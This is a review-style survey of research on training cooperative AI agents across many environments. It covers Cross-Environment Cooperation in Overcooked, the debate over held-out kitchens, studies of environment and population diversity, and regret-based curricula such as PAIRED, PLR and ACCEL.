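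Many training methods give agents a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, and Wolski and colleagues cite evidence that the size of this bonus can by itself change cross-play scores. As its title indicates, *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) links greater randomness to policies that treat symmetrical options alike, which would make agents from separate training runs more compatible even in a single layout. A fair comparison between training in one kitchen and training in many therefore has to use the same bonus in both.

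## Cross-environment cooperation in simulation and with people

Jha and colleagues trained CEC, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) with the same bonus for unpredictable choices, the same network and the same 3 billion training steps, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. Population-based training gives an agent many partners in one kitchen, while CEC trains it in many kitchens with only a copy of itself as a partner. In most of the simulations, population-based training did not produce better partners than CEC, which suggests that agents can learn to work with strangers without practising with varied partners. The results with people are more mixed.

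### Building the kitchens

CEC requires a supply of kitchens in which cooking is possible. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates them by rearranging the five standard Overcooked layouts. Walls in Overcooked double as counters, so every pot, pile of ingredients and serving point sits on a wall.

1. Pick one of the five standard layouts at random and remove the objects and cooks, so that only walls and floor remain.
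2. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point at random on parts of the wall that a cook can reach.
3. Place a second object of each kind on wall that is still free.
4. Place the two cooks. In three of the layouts they can start anywhere on the floor. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, a barrier divides the floor, so the program puts one cook on each side. Otherwise both might start on the same side, cut off from something they need.
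5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees with a probability of one half.
6. Surround it with extra wall until it fills a 9 × 9 grid, so that the network always receives an input of the same size.
7. Compare the positions of the serving points, pots, plate piles and onion piles with those in the five standard layouts. If they all match, discard the kitchen and start again.

Steps 2 and 4 keep the tasks solvable, consistent with the robotics evidence. The program can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ different kitchens, but each uses one of five wall patterns in one of two orientations. The rest of the variety comes from where the objects and cooks are placed.

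The simulator can run 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so 3 billion steps take five hours. (Zhang and colleagues later trained agents on the same kind of kitchens and needed about a day for each agent.) If a training game lasts the standard 400 steps, an agent plays 7.5 million games, so it encounters only about one in 15 billion of the possible kitchens and almost never sees the same one twice.

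### Dual Destination and two harder versions

Jha and colleagues first tried CEC in Dual Destination, the small game in which two agents must stand on different green squares. With unfamiliar partners, CEC agents scored 0.931 in the standard grid, close to the oracle's 0.955, and 0.966 in new random grids. The small difference between the two CEC scores is consistent with ties between solutions causing the remaining failures, since ties are rarer in random grids. FCP agents adapted to new partners in the grid where they had trained, but failed when the squares moved.

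The researchers then made the game harder in two ways. In one version, each agent could see only the 3 × 3 area around it instead of the whole 5 × 5 grid, so it often had to act without knowing what its partner was doing. In the other, they added two pink squares, and the agents could earn points by occupying both green squares or both pink ones. This gave four equally good solutions instead of two. The table shows the scores with unfamiliar partners.

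| Version of the game | CEC | FCP | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted view | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Two pairs of squares, in the grid where FCP and self-play had trained | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Two pairs of squares, in new grids | 0.446 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

CEC came first each time, but with four solutions it earned less than half of its earlier score, a drop that Jha and colleagues describe as slight. Varying the grid evidently helps an agent much less when partners have more ways to misunderstand each other, and most real tasks have far more than four solutions.

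### Cross-play in Overcooked

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues compared CEC with plain self-play, FCP, and E3T, which gives the agent a partly random partner and a network that predicts the partner's next action. For each of these three methods, they trained six agents per standard kitchen. They also trained six CEC agents, each of which had to handle all the kitchens.

In cross-play over the five standard kitchens, the CEC agents averaged 130.5 points, or about six and a half soups. They outscored every rival, even though the rivals had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. This is the study's most surprising result, because it means that varying the kitchens improved cooperation with new partners more than varying the partners did.

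The size of the advantage is uncertain. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged about 166 points in cross-play on the same five kitchens, well above the CEC agents' scores. The two groups trained and tested their agents separately, perhaps with games of different lengths, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a stronger version of self-play might have narrowed the gap.

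Jha and colleagues also tested the agents in 100 generated kitchens that none of them had seen. FCP and E3T agents scored zero in every one, and CEC did far better than all the other methods (p < .0001). Zhang and colleagues later repeated this test with five single-kitchen methods, including MEP and CoMeDi, and all of them failed too. Agents trained in one kitchen therefore seem to learn almost nothing they can use in another. However, the test was much easier for CEC because the same program generated both its training kitchens and the 100 test kitchens.

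CEC would probably have improved with more training, since its cross-play scores were still rising in all five standard kitchens when training stopped. They rose quickly in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where tight spaces leave few ways to work, and slowly in Counter Circuit, where the cooks can pass items across the counter at many points and circle it in either direction.

### Specializing in one kitchen

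CEC agents had a disadvantage in the standard kitchens because they faced a new partner and a new kitchen at the same time. To remove this disadvantage, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a trained agent, giving each copy another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen at a lower learning rate. This added about 3% to the length of training.

After fine-tuning, the agents scored considerably higher in cross-play in the standard kitchens and significantly outperformed both self-play and FCP (p < .01). Either they or the original CEC agents had the highest average in four of the five kitchens. Ordinary self-play in a single kitchen makes agents depend on partners that are copies of themselves, but a short period of it after broad training did not have that effect, or at least not enough to cancel the benefit of knowing the kitchen.

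Fine-tuning made the agents less general. In the 100 generated kitchens, the fine-tuned agents averaged 41.7 points, less than the agents they were copied from. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for an agent that will work in one known place, but the designer would have to repeat it for every new place and accept worse results elsewhere.

### Partners trained by other methods

Chirra and colleagues point out that good cross-play between runs of one method is necessary for coordinating with new partners but not sufficient. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents from every method with agents from every other method. With partners from other methods, CEC agents did about as well as population-trained agents did. This result is weaker than their lead in cross-play, but still good for agents that were new to the kitchens.

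They also used the scores from these pairings to simulate a population in which each member chooses a training method. In this model, known as the replicator dynamic, a method spreads if it earns more than the population's average. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses method $i$, and the table $A$ contains the average score for each pairing of methods, then the share changes at the rate

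$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the average score of method $i$ with a randomly chosen member of the population, and the second is the average of this score over all members. In both the standard and the generated kitchens, the population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version.

The simulated population contains no people, and its outcome is less independent of the cross-play scores than it seems. As a method spreads, its agents play each other more often, so a method that does very well with its own kind can take over even if it is mediocre with others. If two methods each score 100 with their own kind and 20 with the other, whichever is more common at the start will drive out the other.

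The agents' movements in Counter Circuit show how CEC changes their behavior. One self-play agent had learned to circle the counter clockwise, with the cook at the top doing most of the work. Another had learned to circle it anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing most of the work, and the two struggled when paired. A CEC agent could work with either. Self-play agents tended to follow a fixed route and use only one pot, while CEC agents covered more of the floor and spent most time near the two pots, the ingredients, the plates and the serving point. Jha and colleagues put more weight on this time near useful objects than on floor coverage as evidence of adaptability, because an agent that moved at random would also cover the floor evenly.

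CEC agents from separate runs still form different conventions, though. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of a group disagree about what to do, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H_{\text{group}}(s) - H_{\text{single}}(s)\big]$$

Both terms are entropies, the measure of unpredictability that MEP also uses. $H_{\text{group}}(s)$ is the entropy of the group's average policy in situation $s$, and $H_{\text{single}}(s)$ is the average entropy of the agents' individual policies in that situation. The divergence is zero if all the agents choose each action with the same probability in every situation, and it grows as their policies become more different. Over the five standard kitchens, it averaged 0.299 for eight CEC agents and 0.309 for the self-play agents that serve as partners in FCP. The CEC agents' policies were more alike than the self-play agents'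 in Coordination Ring (0.245 against 0.384), but less alike in Asymmetric Advantages (0.387 against 0.242).

CEC agents therefore disagree with one another about as much as ordinary self-play agents do, yet they cooperated better in Jha and colleagues' tests. The most likely explanation is that they cope well with a partner who does something different. It is also possible that many of their disagreements concern choices that don't affect the partner.

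### Memory and network design

Jha and colleagues gave CEC agents a recurrent memory so that the agents could adapt within a game, which would agree with the finding in robotics that policies with a memory cope better with varied physics. Without the memory, the agents failed to learn Overcooked properly, as they had in Dual Destination.

However, the agents without a memory did badly even during training, when their only partner was a copy of themselves, so the experiment does not show whether memory helps with unfamiliar partners in particular. Better evidence would be an agent that learns to cook well in many kitchens without a memory but does worse than usual with a stranger. Another test would be to train CEC agents normally and erase their memory during a game with a new partner, as Akkaya and colleagues erased the robot hand's memory.

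Other features of the network may also matter. *InfiniteKitchen* (Jha, Jaques and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), a forerunner of the CEC study, found that training in varied kitchens improved cooperation with new partners, and that graph neural networks scored highest across many layouts. A graph neural network treats its input as a set of items and the connections between them, which may help it recognize the same task in a different arrangement. The CEC study used a more conventional network that reads the kitchen as a grid, so its results may understate what the method can do.

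### The study with people

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, which they considered the hardest of the standard kitchens. Each person played several rounds of 200 steps with different types of agent in random order. After each round, participants answered seven questions, including whether the agent had adapted to them, whether it had got in their way and whether they had enjoyed playing with it.

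When paired with people, CEC agents scored significantly higher than FCP agents (p < .001) and also higher than self-play agents, but lower than E3T agents. The fine-tuned version of CEC ranked the same way against these three.

However, participants on average preferred CEC to all the other methods. They rated it the most adaptable, most consistent, least frustrating and most enjoyable to play with. CEC agents also collided with people less often than any other type.

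Some of the self-play and FCP agents had trained in a different kitchen. People achieved very little with these agents and found them the most frustrating of all. People's ability to adapt had helped self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' study, but it was evidently not enough to make up for an agent's lack of training in the kitchen being used.

The agents that participants rated significantly higher than FCP and E3T (both p < .01) were the fine-tuned ones, which had practised in the test kitchen. The seven rating questions also overlap heavily, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely people's answers to a set of questions go together) of 0.87 out of a possible 1. A person who liked an agent probably gave it good marks on everything, so coming first on seven questions is not much stronger evidence than coming first on one. All the participants spoke fluent English, and Jha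 and colleagues acknowledge that people from other cultures might play differently and judge the agents differently.

### Keeping out of the way

Jha and colleagues suggest that people preferred CEC agents, despite scoring less with them, because the agents had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions, which helps in nearly every kitchen and with nearly every partner. They noticed that CEC agents were much better at getting out of a person's way, even when this lowered the score somewhat. They add that an agent that adapts to a person will score less if the person plays badly, while E3T may focus more on the score.

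The first part of the explanation is plausible. Two copies of an agent lose time in any layout when they block each other, so training across many layouts rewards the agent for avoiding its partner wherever they meet. But learning to travel in a particular direction helps only in kitchens with a loop.

But the study doesn't establish that such a norm exists. The researchers counted collisions without changing anything that might cause them. An agent that moves less, or waits until the person has finished, also collides less often. Counting collisions per hundred moves or per soup would help rule out these explanations. Training an agent in a single kitchen with a penalty for collisions would be a stronger test. If people liked that agent as much as CEC, polite movement would explain the ratings, and training in varied kitchens would be only one way to produce it.

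An agent that steps aside for everyone in the same way may seem very adaptable to its human partners, even though it isn't adapting to any of them individually. This could be why participants rated CEC as adaptable, although Zhang and colleagues found no sign that a CEC agent tracks its partner's skill.

It is also unclear why the CEC agents scored lower. E3T trained only in the test kitchen, which might by itself explain its lead over the original CEC agents. This is a weaker explanation for its lead over the fine-tuned CEC agents, which also trained there, though for only 100 million steps. They may have needed more training there, or E3T's random partner and its predictions of the partner's actions may prepare an agent for people in a way that varied kitchens do not.

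### What "held-out" means

The main criticism of CEC concerns the claim that its agents can work in kitchens they have never seen. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues argue that CEC trains on variations of the kitchens used to test it, and so assumes that the designer already knows roughly what the test will be. They make this argument in the 2025 version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, which presents a rival benchmark that also trains agents in many kitchens and tests them in new ones. They were replying to Jha and colleagues, who had noted that the benchmark's 2024 version allowed impossible kitchens and that its agents did poorly with new partners.

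Both groups say that they hold the test kitchens out of training, but they mean different things by it.

| | CEC | Overcooked Generalisation Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Walls in training | The patterns of the five standard kitchens | Between 1 and 15 walls, which a program places at random or learns to place |
| Can the cooks always make soup? | Yes, by construction | No: about a quarter of the random kitchens are impossible |
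| What training leaves out | Kitchens whose objects are all in the same positions as in a standard kitchen | Any use of the test kitchens or their structure |
| New kitchens in the test | The five standard kitchens and 100 from the training program | The five standard kitchens and 32 others |

The criticism describes the method accurately. A CEC agent may train in a kitchen with the exact walls of Counter Circuit and a pot one cell away from its usual place. The check in step 7 of the generator does little to prevent this. It removes hardly any kitchens from training, because there are so many possible kitchens that the program would almost never reproduce a standard one by chance.

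Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 kitchens, made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing a simple square room and some random layouts. Kitchens made from the same starting layout have the same best strategy, apart from direction. The CEC agents averaged 0.46 points (± 2.6), or about one soup in every 43 games at 20 points a soup. The researchers' own best agents averaged 19.9 points, or about one soup a game. They conclude that CEC agents learn brittle strategies that depend on the five standard layouts.

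If the result is right, it contradicts the idea that CEC agents have learned the general structure of the task. An agent that had learned that the task is to cook onions and deliver soup should manage in a plain square room, which is hardly more difficult than Cramped Room. Half of the training kitchens were rotated, so a new orientation shouldn't have been a serious obstacle either.

The evidence is thin, however. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and do not report how long they trained the agents or how well the agents did in the kitchens CEC was designed for. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell whether they had reproduced CEC. A score this close to zero could also have a technical cause. For example, CEC agents take as input a kitchen in a 9 × 9 grid with extra wall around it, and might fail if the test kitchens were positioned differently in the grid.

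The test is also narrower than the conclusion. Ruhdorfer and colleagues write that CEC agents cannot adapt to unfamiliar partners either, but they designed the 32 kitchens for self-play, in which an agent works with a copy of itself. An agent that fails there has failed to cope with the kitchen, so the result doesn't show how it would work with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen it could handle.

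Jha and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Two of them, Liang and Jaques, also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper, which cites the challenge as one of the few studies to train agents across several kitchens but does not discuss the retest. Zhang and colleagues used the same generator and again treated the five standard kitchens as held out.

The dispute does little to weaken the evidence that varying the kitchen helps an agent work with unfamiliar partners. In the standard kitchens, the self-play, FCP and E3T agents had trained with the same walls and object positions as in the test, so the test layouts were more familiar to them than to the CEC agents. Familiar walls therefore cannot explain why CEC agents did better in cross-play, or why people scored higher with them than with FCP agents.

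The claim about new environments is in more doubt. Jha and colleagues have shown that CEC agents can cope with rearranged objects in familiar floor plans, but the only published test on new floor plans suggests that the agents can't cope with those. A simple experiment would be more informative than the retest. Researchers could train CEC agents with four of the five wall patterns, test them with the fifth, and repeat this for each pattern. The kitchens would still be solvable and the input format would be the same as in training, so a large drop in scores would mean that the agents depend on having seen the walls before.

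## How many training environments, and how different

A program can generate thousands of kitchens that require much the same coordination from two cooks. Moving a pot one cell along the wall of an open room creates a new layout, but the cooks still only have to stay out of each other's way. If the program instead adds a counter that cuts the room in two, they have to hand items across. The breadth of training therefore depends on both the number of layouts and the variety of coordination they require. The CEC generator, for instance, can produce an enormous number of kitchens but uses only five wall patterns. Researchers have measured the effect of the number of layouts much more thoroughly than the effect of variety.

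### From one layout to ten thousand

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022), McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained agents by self-play in four grid-based games. They trained the agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated layouts and tested them on 100 held-out layouts.

- In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples, each for its own reward. Apples never grow back in a patch that the players have stripped bare, so greedy picking hurts the whole group.
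- In Traffic Navigation, eight players each earn a point for reaching a goal and lose one for every collision.
- Overcooked follows nearly the standard rules, but each cook sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag.

For each number of layouts, the researchers did ten training runs (nine in Capture the Flag). Within a run, each larger set of layouts contained the smaller ones. The researchers calculated the generalization gap, the difference between the average score on the training layouts and the average on the held-out ones. Because the games are scored on different scales, the table gives the held-out score as a percentage of the training score.

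| Training layouts | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 48% | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 97% | 86% | 29% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 96% | 93% |

McKee and colleagues conclude that the gap between scores in training layouts and new ones approaches zero at about 1,000 training layouts. Overcooked is a partial exception, because agents trained in 1,000 kitchens averaged 297 points in those kitchens and 245 in new ones, a gap of 52 points, or about two and a half soups. With 10,000 kitchens the gap shrank to 10 points, although this change is not statistically significant by itself (p = .35). Agents trained in a single kitchen averaged 0.4 points in new ones, consistent with the zeros that Jha and colleagues later recorded for single-kitchen methods.

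A thousand layouts is not enough in every game. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites earlier work on CoinRun, a single-player platform game, in which agents trained on 16,000 levels still did noticeably better on those levels than on new ones.

The benefit of adding environments shrinks quickly. In Overcooked, the held-out score rose by 142 points between 100 and 1,000 kitchens, but by only 29 between 1,000 and 10,000. Training on more kitchens also lowered the score in the training kitchens, from 360 points with one kitchen to 284 with 10,000, a loss of about a fifth. Robot engineers accept a similar loss in simulation when they randomize widely. McKee and colleagues trained each agent until its reward levelled off, so too little training probably doesn't explain the loss. A larger network might reduce it.

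### Pairing broad and narrow agents

McKee and colleagues also tested mixed groups, in which some agents had trained on more layouts than others. The results varied by game.

In HarvestPatch, an agent earned the most when it had trained on one layout and its five companions had trained on 10,000. It earned the least when the roles were reversed. Each player keeps its own apples in this game, so broad training seems to have benefited an agent's companions more than the agent itself.

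In Traffic Navigation, the number of training layouts made no difference on a layout that all the agents had trained on. On held-out layouts, an agent's reward rose with the number of layouts it had trained on and with the number its companions had trained on.

In Overcooked, the same pattern appeared in held-out kitchens, where pairs did best when both cooks had trained in 10,000 kitchens. In a kitchen from the training set, however, agents trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens scored highest. Pairs generally did worse there if one cook had trained only in that kitchen and the other had trained in more kitchens.

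For Capture the Flag, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two sides have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected share of wins for side $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

| Training layouts | Rating on the training layout | Rating on held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
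| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On held-out layouts, a team trained on 100 layouts should win about 94% of its games against a team trained on 10, but a team trained on 10,000 should win only 53% against one trained on 1,000. On the training layout, the agents trained on 100 layouts were the strongest and should beat those trained on 10,000 in two games out of three.

The Overcooked results show that broadly trained agents make better partners in new kitchens, but much of this may be because they are better at the task itself, which would help any partner. McKee and colleagues group their scores only by how many layouts each agent had trained on, and don't separate scores for copies of one agent paired together from scores for agents trained in separate runs. The argument for environment randomization depends on agents from separate runs settling on more compatible conventions as the number of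 layouts grows, and these results can't show whether they do.

### More partners in a single layout

In a parallel experiment, McKee and colleagues used one training layout and varied the number of agents that trained together from one to eight (up to 16 in Capture the Flag). They measured diversity by expected action variation, which is roughly the probability that two agents drawn from the population would act differently in the same situation. This measure rose with population size in every game, and in Overcooked it went from 0 with one agent to 0.54 with eight.

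Larger populations produced better agents in two of the four games. In Overcooked, the average cross-play reward rose from 200 points for self-play agents to 264 for populations of two and 303 for populations of eight. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 to 1123 with eight agents and 1145 with 16. Population size had no detectable effect in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. In Traffic Navigation the agents hardly differed from one another (0.18 with eight agents), which might explain the result, but in HarvestPatch they differed almost as much as in Overcooked. Variety among partners evidently helps only where their differences matter to the player working with them.

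All of these tests took place on the training layout, so they don't show whether a larger population helps on a new layout. McKee and colleagues didn't test their agents with humans in either experiment. They only suggest that more general agents might cope better with differences between people.

### Human teammates on generated maps

One earlier study did combine generated layouts with human teammates. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each game took place either in a newly generated indoor maze or on one of about 1,000 generated outdoor maps. Teammates and opponents came from the same 30 agents, with a preference for those of similar skill. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

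Forty people with experience of such games then played in tournaments on new indoor maps. The organizers randomly teamed them with other people or with agents, did not tell them which players were agents, and did not let them communicate. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. The researchers infer that their agents can cooperate with people they have never met.

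Varied maps may have contributed to this, but the study can't show how much, because every agent that played with people had trained both on varied maps and with varied teammates. The researchers built weaker versions of the agent for comparison, including some that trained by self-play instead of in a population, but every version trained on generated maps. Separating the two causes would have required pairing people with an agent trained in the population on a single map, and with another trained alone on many maps.

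Winning is also an imperfect sign of cooperation. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they aimed at, compared with 48% for people, and an accurate shooter helps its team even if it ignores its teammate. The ratings cannot separate individual skill from cooperation, because Jaderberg and colleagues calculated a team's strength by adding up its members' skills.

A smaller test suggests that the agents still had fixed habits. Two professional games testers played against a pair of agents on one complicated map that was new to the agents. After six hours the testers could win consistently, because they had learned the agents' preferred routes and how to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

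### Searching for different kinds of coordination

To vary coordination deliberately, a designer has to choose layouts by the behaviour they produce. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) does this with an automatic search for Overcooked kitchens.

1. A neural network turns a list of 32 numbers into a kitchen. It learned to do so from 77 kitchens based on the commercial Overcooked games, together with their mirror images.
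2. A second program repairs the kitchen with the cheapest changes that make it usable. There must be one or two of each kind of object, and both cooks must be able to reach everything.
3. A robot and a simulated human cook two soups in the kitchen. The program records how they coordinated, for instance how many more onions the robot carried than the human, or how much of the time both were moving.
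4. An archive has one place for each combination of these measurements. The kitchen takes the place that matches its measurements if that place is empty or if the team performed better than in the kitchen already there.
5. The search shifts towards lists of numbers that lead to new or better entries, and returns to the first step. It tries 10,000 kitchens in all.

In some of the resulting kitchens, the objects lined a narrow corridor and whichever cook stood inside did all the work. In others, each cook had a pot close by and they shared the work equally. The search filled 624 places in the archive. Random sampling from the same network filled 563 and missed many kitchens with long corridors and dead ends. Ordinary random generation may therefore leave out some of the layouts where coordination is hardest, just as uniform sampling gave Mehta and colleagues' simulated robot too little practice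 with the settings it needed.

The repair step also limits the variety, because it rules out kitchens like Forced Coordination, in which the cooks have to hand items over.

Fontaine and colleagues then asked 27 people to cook with the robot in 12 of the kitchens. The researchers had chosen three for an even division of work, three for an uneven one, three for smooth teamwork and three for poor teamwork. The robot used the same planning method in every kitchen, estimating what the person was about to do and picking its next job accordingly.

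Most of the differences seen in simulation reappeared with people. In the "uneven" kitchens, the gap between person and robot was larger for onions carried (p < .001) and orders delivered (p = .01), but not significantly larger for plates. In the "smooth" kitchens, the partners were active at the same time for more of the game (p < .001). The time they spent stuck did not differ, because people quickly gave way to the robot.

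The study shows that changing the layout can change how a person and a robot work together, even if the robot's method stays the same. The robot did not learn from the layouts, so the study does not show that practice in such layouts makes a better partner. The kind of coordination also depends partly on the human partner. When the simulated human acted at random half of the time, the ranking of kitchens by simultaneous movement correlated only weakly with the original ranking (0.34).

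### What a layout requires of its players

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a layout differently, by the share of free floor where one cook can stand without preventing the other from finishing a job. The share was 64% in its easy kitchen and 20% in its hard one. This measure can be calculated from the map alone, but it captures little besides crowding.

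Kitchens that look alike can also require different teamwork. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests agents on pairs of kitchens with similar geometry but different placement of important items. In one training kitchen, a sign on each side of a dividing wall shows both cooks which recipe to make. If only one cook could see a sign, the room would be almost unchanged, but the other cook would have to work out the recipe from its partner's behaviour.

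McKee and colleagues acknowledge that their layouts may differ in ways that don't matter to the agents. Such variation can still discourage memorizing, as random textures do for a robot's vision network. But if each cook can work alone in every training kitchen, adding more kitchens won't force an agent to learn to pass onions to a partner who is waiting for them.

Whether a layout requires cooperation also affects how well a score measures it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measures how much partners rely on each other's actions. According to Molinghen and colleagues' summary, teams with similar scores could differ greatly in how much they relied on each other in a kitchen where cooperation was optional, but score and reliance were closely correlated where cooperation was necessary.

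Molinghen and colleagues studied both the number of training layouts and whether those layouts required cooperation, using a game where agents must get past coloured lasers to reach exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let a teammate pass, but it earns no reward for doing so. They used a logic solver to separate layouts that a team can complete without this help from those where every solution within the time limit includes it. They then trained agents with five learning algorithms and tested them on new layouts of the same kind.

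Where help was optional, increasing the number of training layouts from 1 to 500 raised the average share of agents reaching an exit from 31% to 81%, and whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. Where help was necessary, more layouts still let more agents get out, but the share reached only 29%, and whole teams succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts. Agents learned least on layouts where one agent had to assist several others.

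The teams in this experiment contained no unfamiliar partners, so clashing conventions did not cause their failures. Blocking a beam earned no reward in itself, and the agents probably did it too rarely to learn its value. A designer who adds layouts that require cooperation may therefore also have to control when agents encounter them, or the agents will learn only the parts of the task they can do alone.

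## Curricula over environments

A curriculum controls which layouts an agent practises on at each stage of training. This matters because the agent may learn nothing from very hard layouts if it meets them too early, and it stops improving if it practises only on easy ones. Automatic Domain Randomization created a curriculum for OpenAI's robot hand by gradually widening numerical ranges, but a kitchen has no single setting that makes it slightly harder, since moving a pot by one cell can make the task easier, harder or impossible.

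*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) defines unsupervised environment design as a family of methods for choosing environments automatically. The designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and a rule selects particular environments, called levels, to suit the agent's current policy. Domain randomization is the simplest of these methods because it draws levels uniformly and ignores the policy.

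### Worst cases and regret

Uniform sampling wastes practice if the agent can learn little from most random levels. Training on whichever level the agent does worst on can also waste practice, because that level is often impossible. Suppose an agent can practise in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Soups the agent serves | Most soups anyone could serve | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the stove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
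| Narrow corridor | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Open room | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Worst-case selection picks the kitchen with the unreachable stove, where the agent can learn nothing. Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score, is zero there and highest in the narrow corridor. If $V(\pi, m)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on level $m$, a regret-based method looks for

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{m}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi', m) - V(\pi, m)\Big]$$

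Under the minimax-regret objective, the selection rule searches for the level with the highest regret, and training lowers the agent's regret on that level.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, minimizing the highest regret produces a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. The first condition is that every result is clearly a success or a failure, so that the difference between the worst success and the best failure is larger than any difference among successes or among failures. The second is that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret never exceeds the difference between two successes or two failures, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a larger regret there. Uniform sampling offers no such guarantee, since it rewards only a good average.

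### PAIRED: a generator and two agents

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly invented level, so regret has to be estimated. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent in PAIRED, a method that trains a generator and both agents together.

1. The generator builds a level, for instance by placing the walls of a maze one at a time.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to train, attempts the level several times. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
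3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. If the agents' reward also favours speed, the antagonist scores more on short, simple levels, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to make harder levels to maintain the gap between the two agents' scores.

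On two large human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained on worst-case levels succeeded in 10% and 0%. Agents trained on uniformly random levels, where blocks rarely form the long corridors of a real maze, never succeeded.

The theory assumes that the generator and both agents reach an equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing its behaviour, but training may not produce one. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a car-racing task in which PAIRED failed in this way. The generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler over time instead of harder. By the end, the protagonist drove poorly even on simple tracks.

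### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) does without a learned generator. It draws levels at random and returns to the ones that seem most useful. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, give each level a score after the agent has played it. At the start of each episode, the program either draws a new level or replays an old one, choosing level $i$ with probability

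$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{h_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h_j^{1/\beta}} + \kappa\,\frac{c-c_i}{\sum_j (c-c_j)}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 for the level with the highest score, 1/2 for the second highest, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the ranking counts. In the second fraction, $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $c_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$, so this fraction favours levels whose scores may be out of date. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two fractions.

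During training, the agent predicts how much reward it will collect from each situation, and the original score measures the error in these predictions. The predictions are fairly accurate on levels the agent always solves or always fails, and least accurate on levels it is just learning to solve. Selecting levels by this error improved performance on new levels in 10 of the 16 video games in a standard benchmark.

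The 2021 study replaced this score with two estimates of regret. If $A_t$ is the amount by which the outcome from step $t$ exceeded the agent's prediction, $\hat V(s_t)$ is the prediction itself, $R_{\max}$ is the agent's highest score on the level so far, and $T$ is the number of steps, the estimates are

$$\text{positive value loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(A_t, 0) \qquad\quad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

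Jiang and colleagues also stopped training the agent on newly drawn levels and used them only as candidates for replay. They prove that, with this change and a true measure of regret, the agent minimizes its highest regret at equilibrium. In mazes, their agents did significantly better after 250 million training steps than PAIRED agents did after 3 billion. In racing, they outperformed both PAIRED and uniform randomization on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits.

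ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds an editor to PLR. The editor makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, and ACCEL keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high enough. A complicated level can therefore develop through many small edits instead of having to be generated at random in one step.

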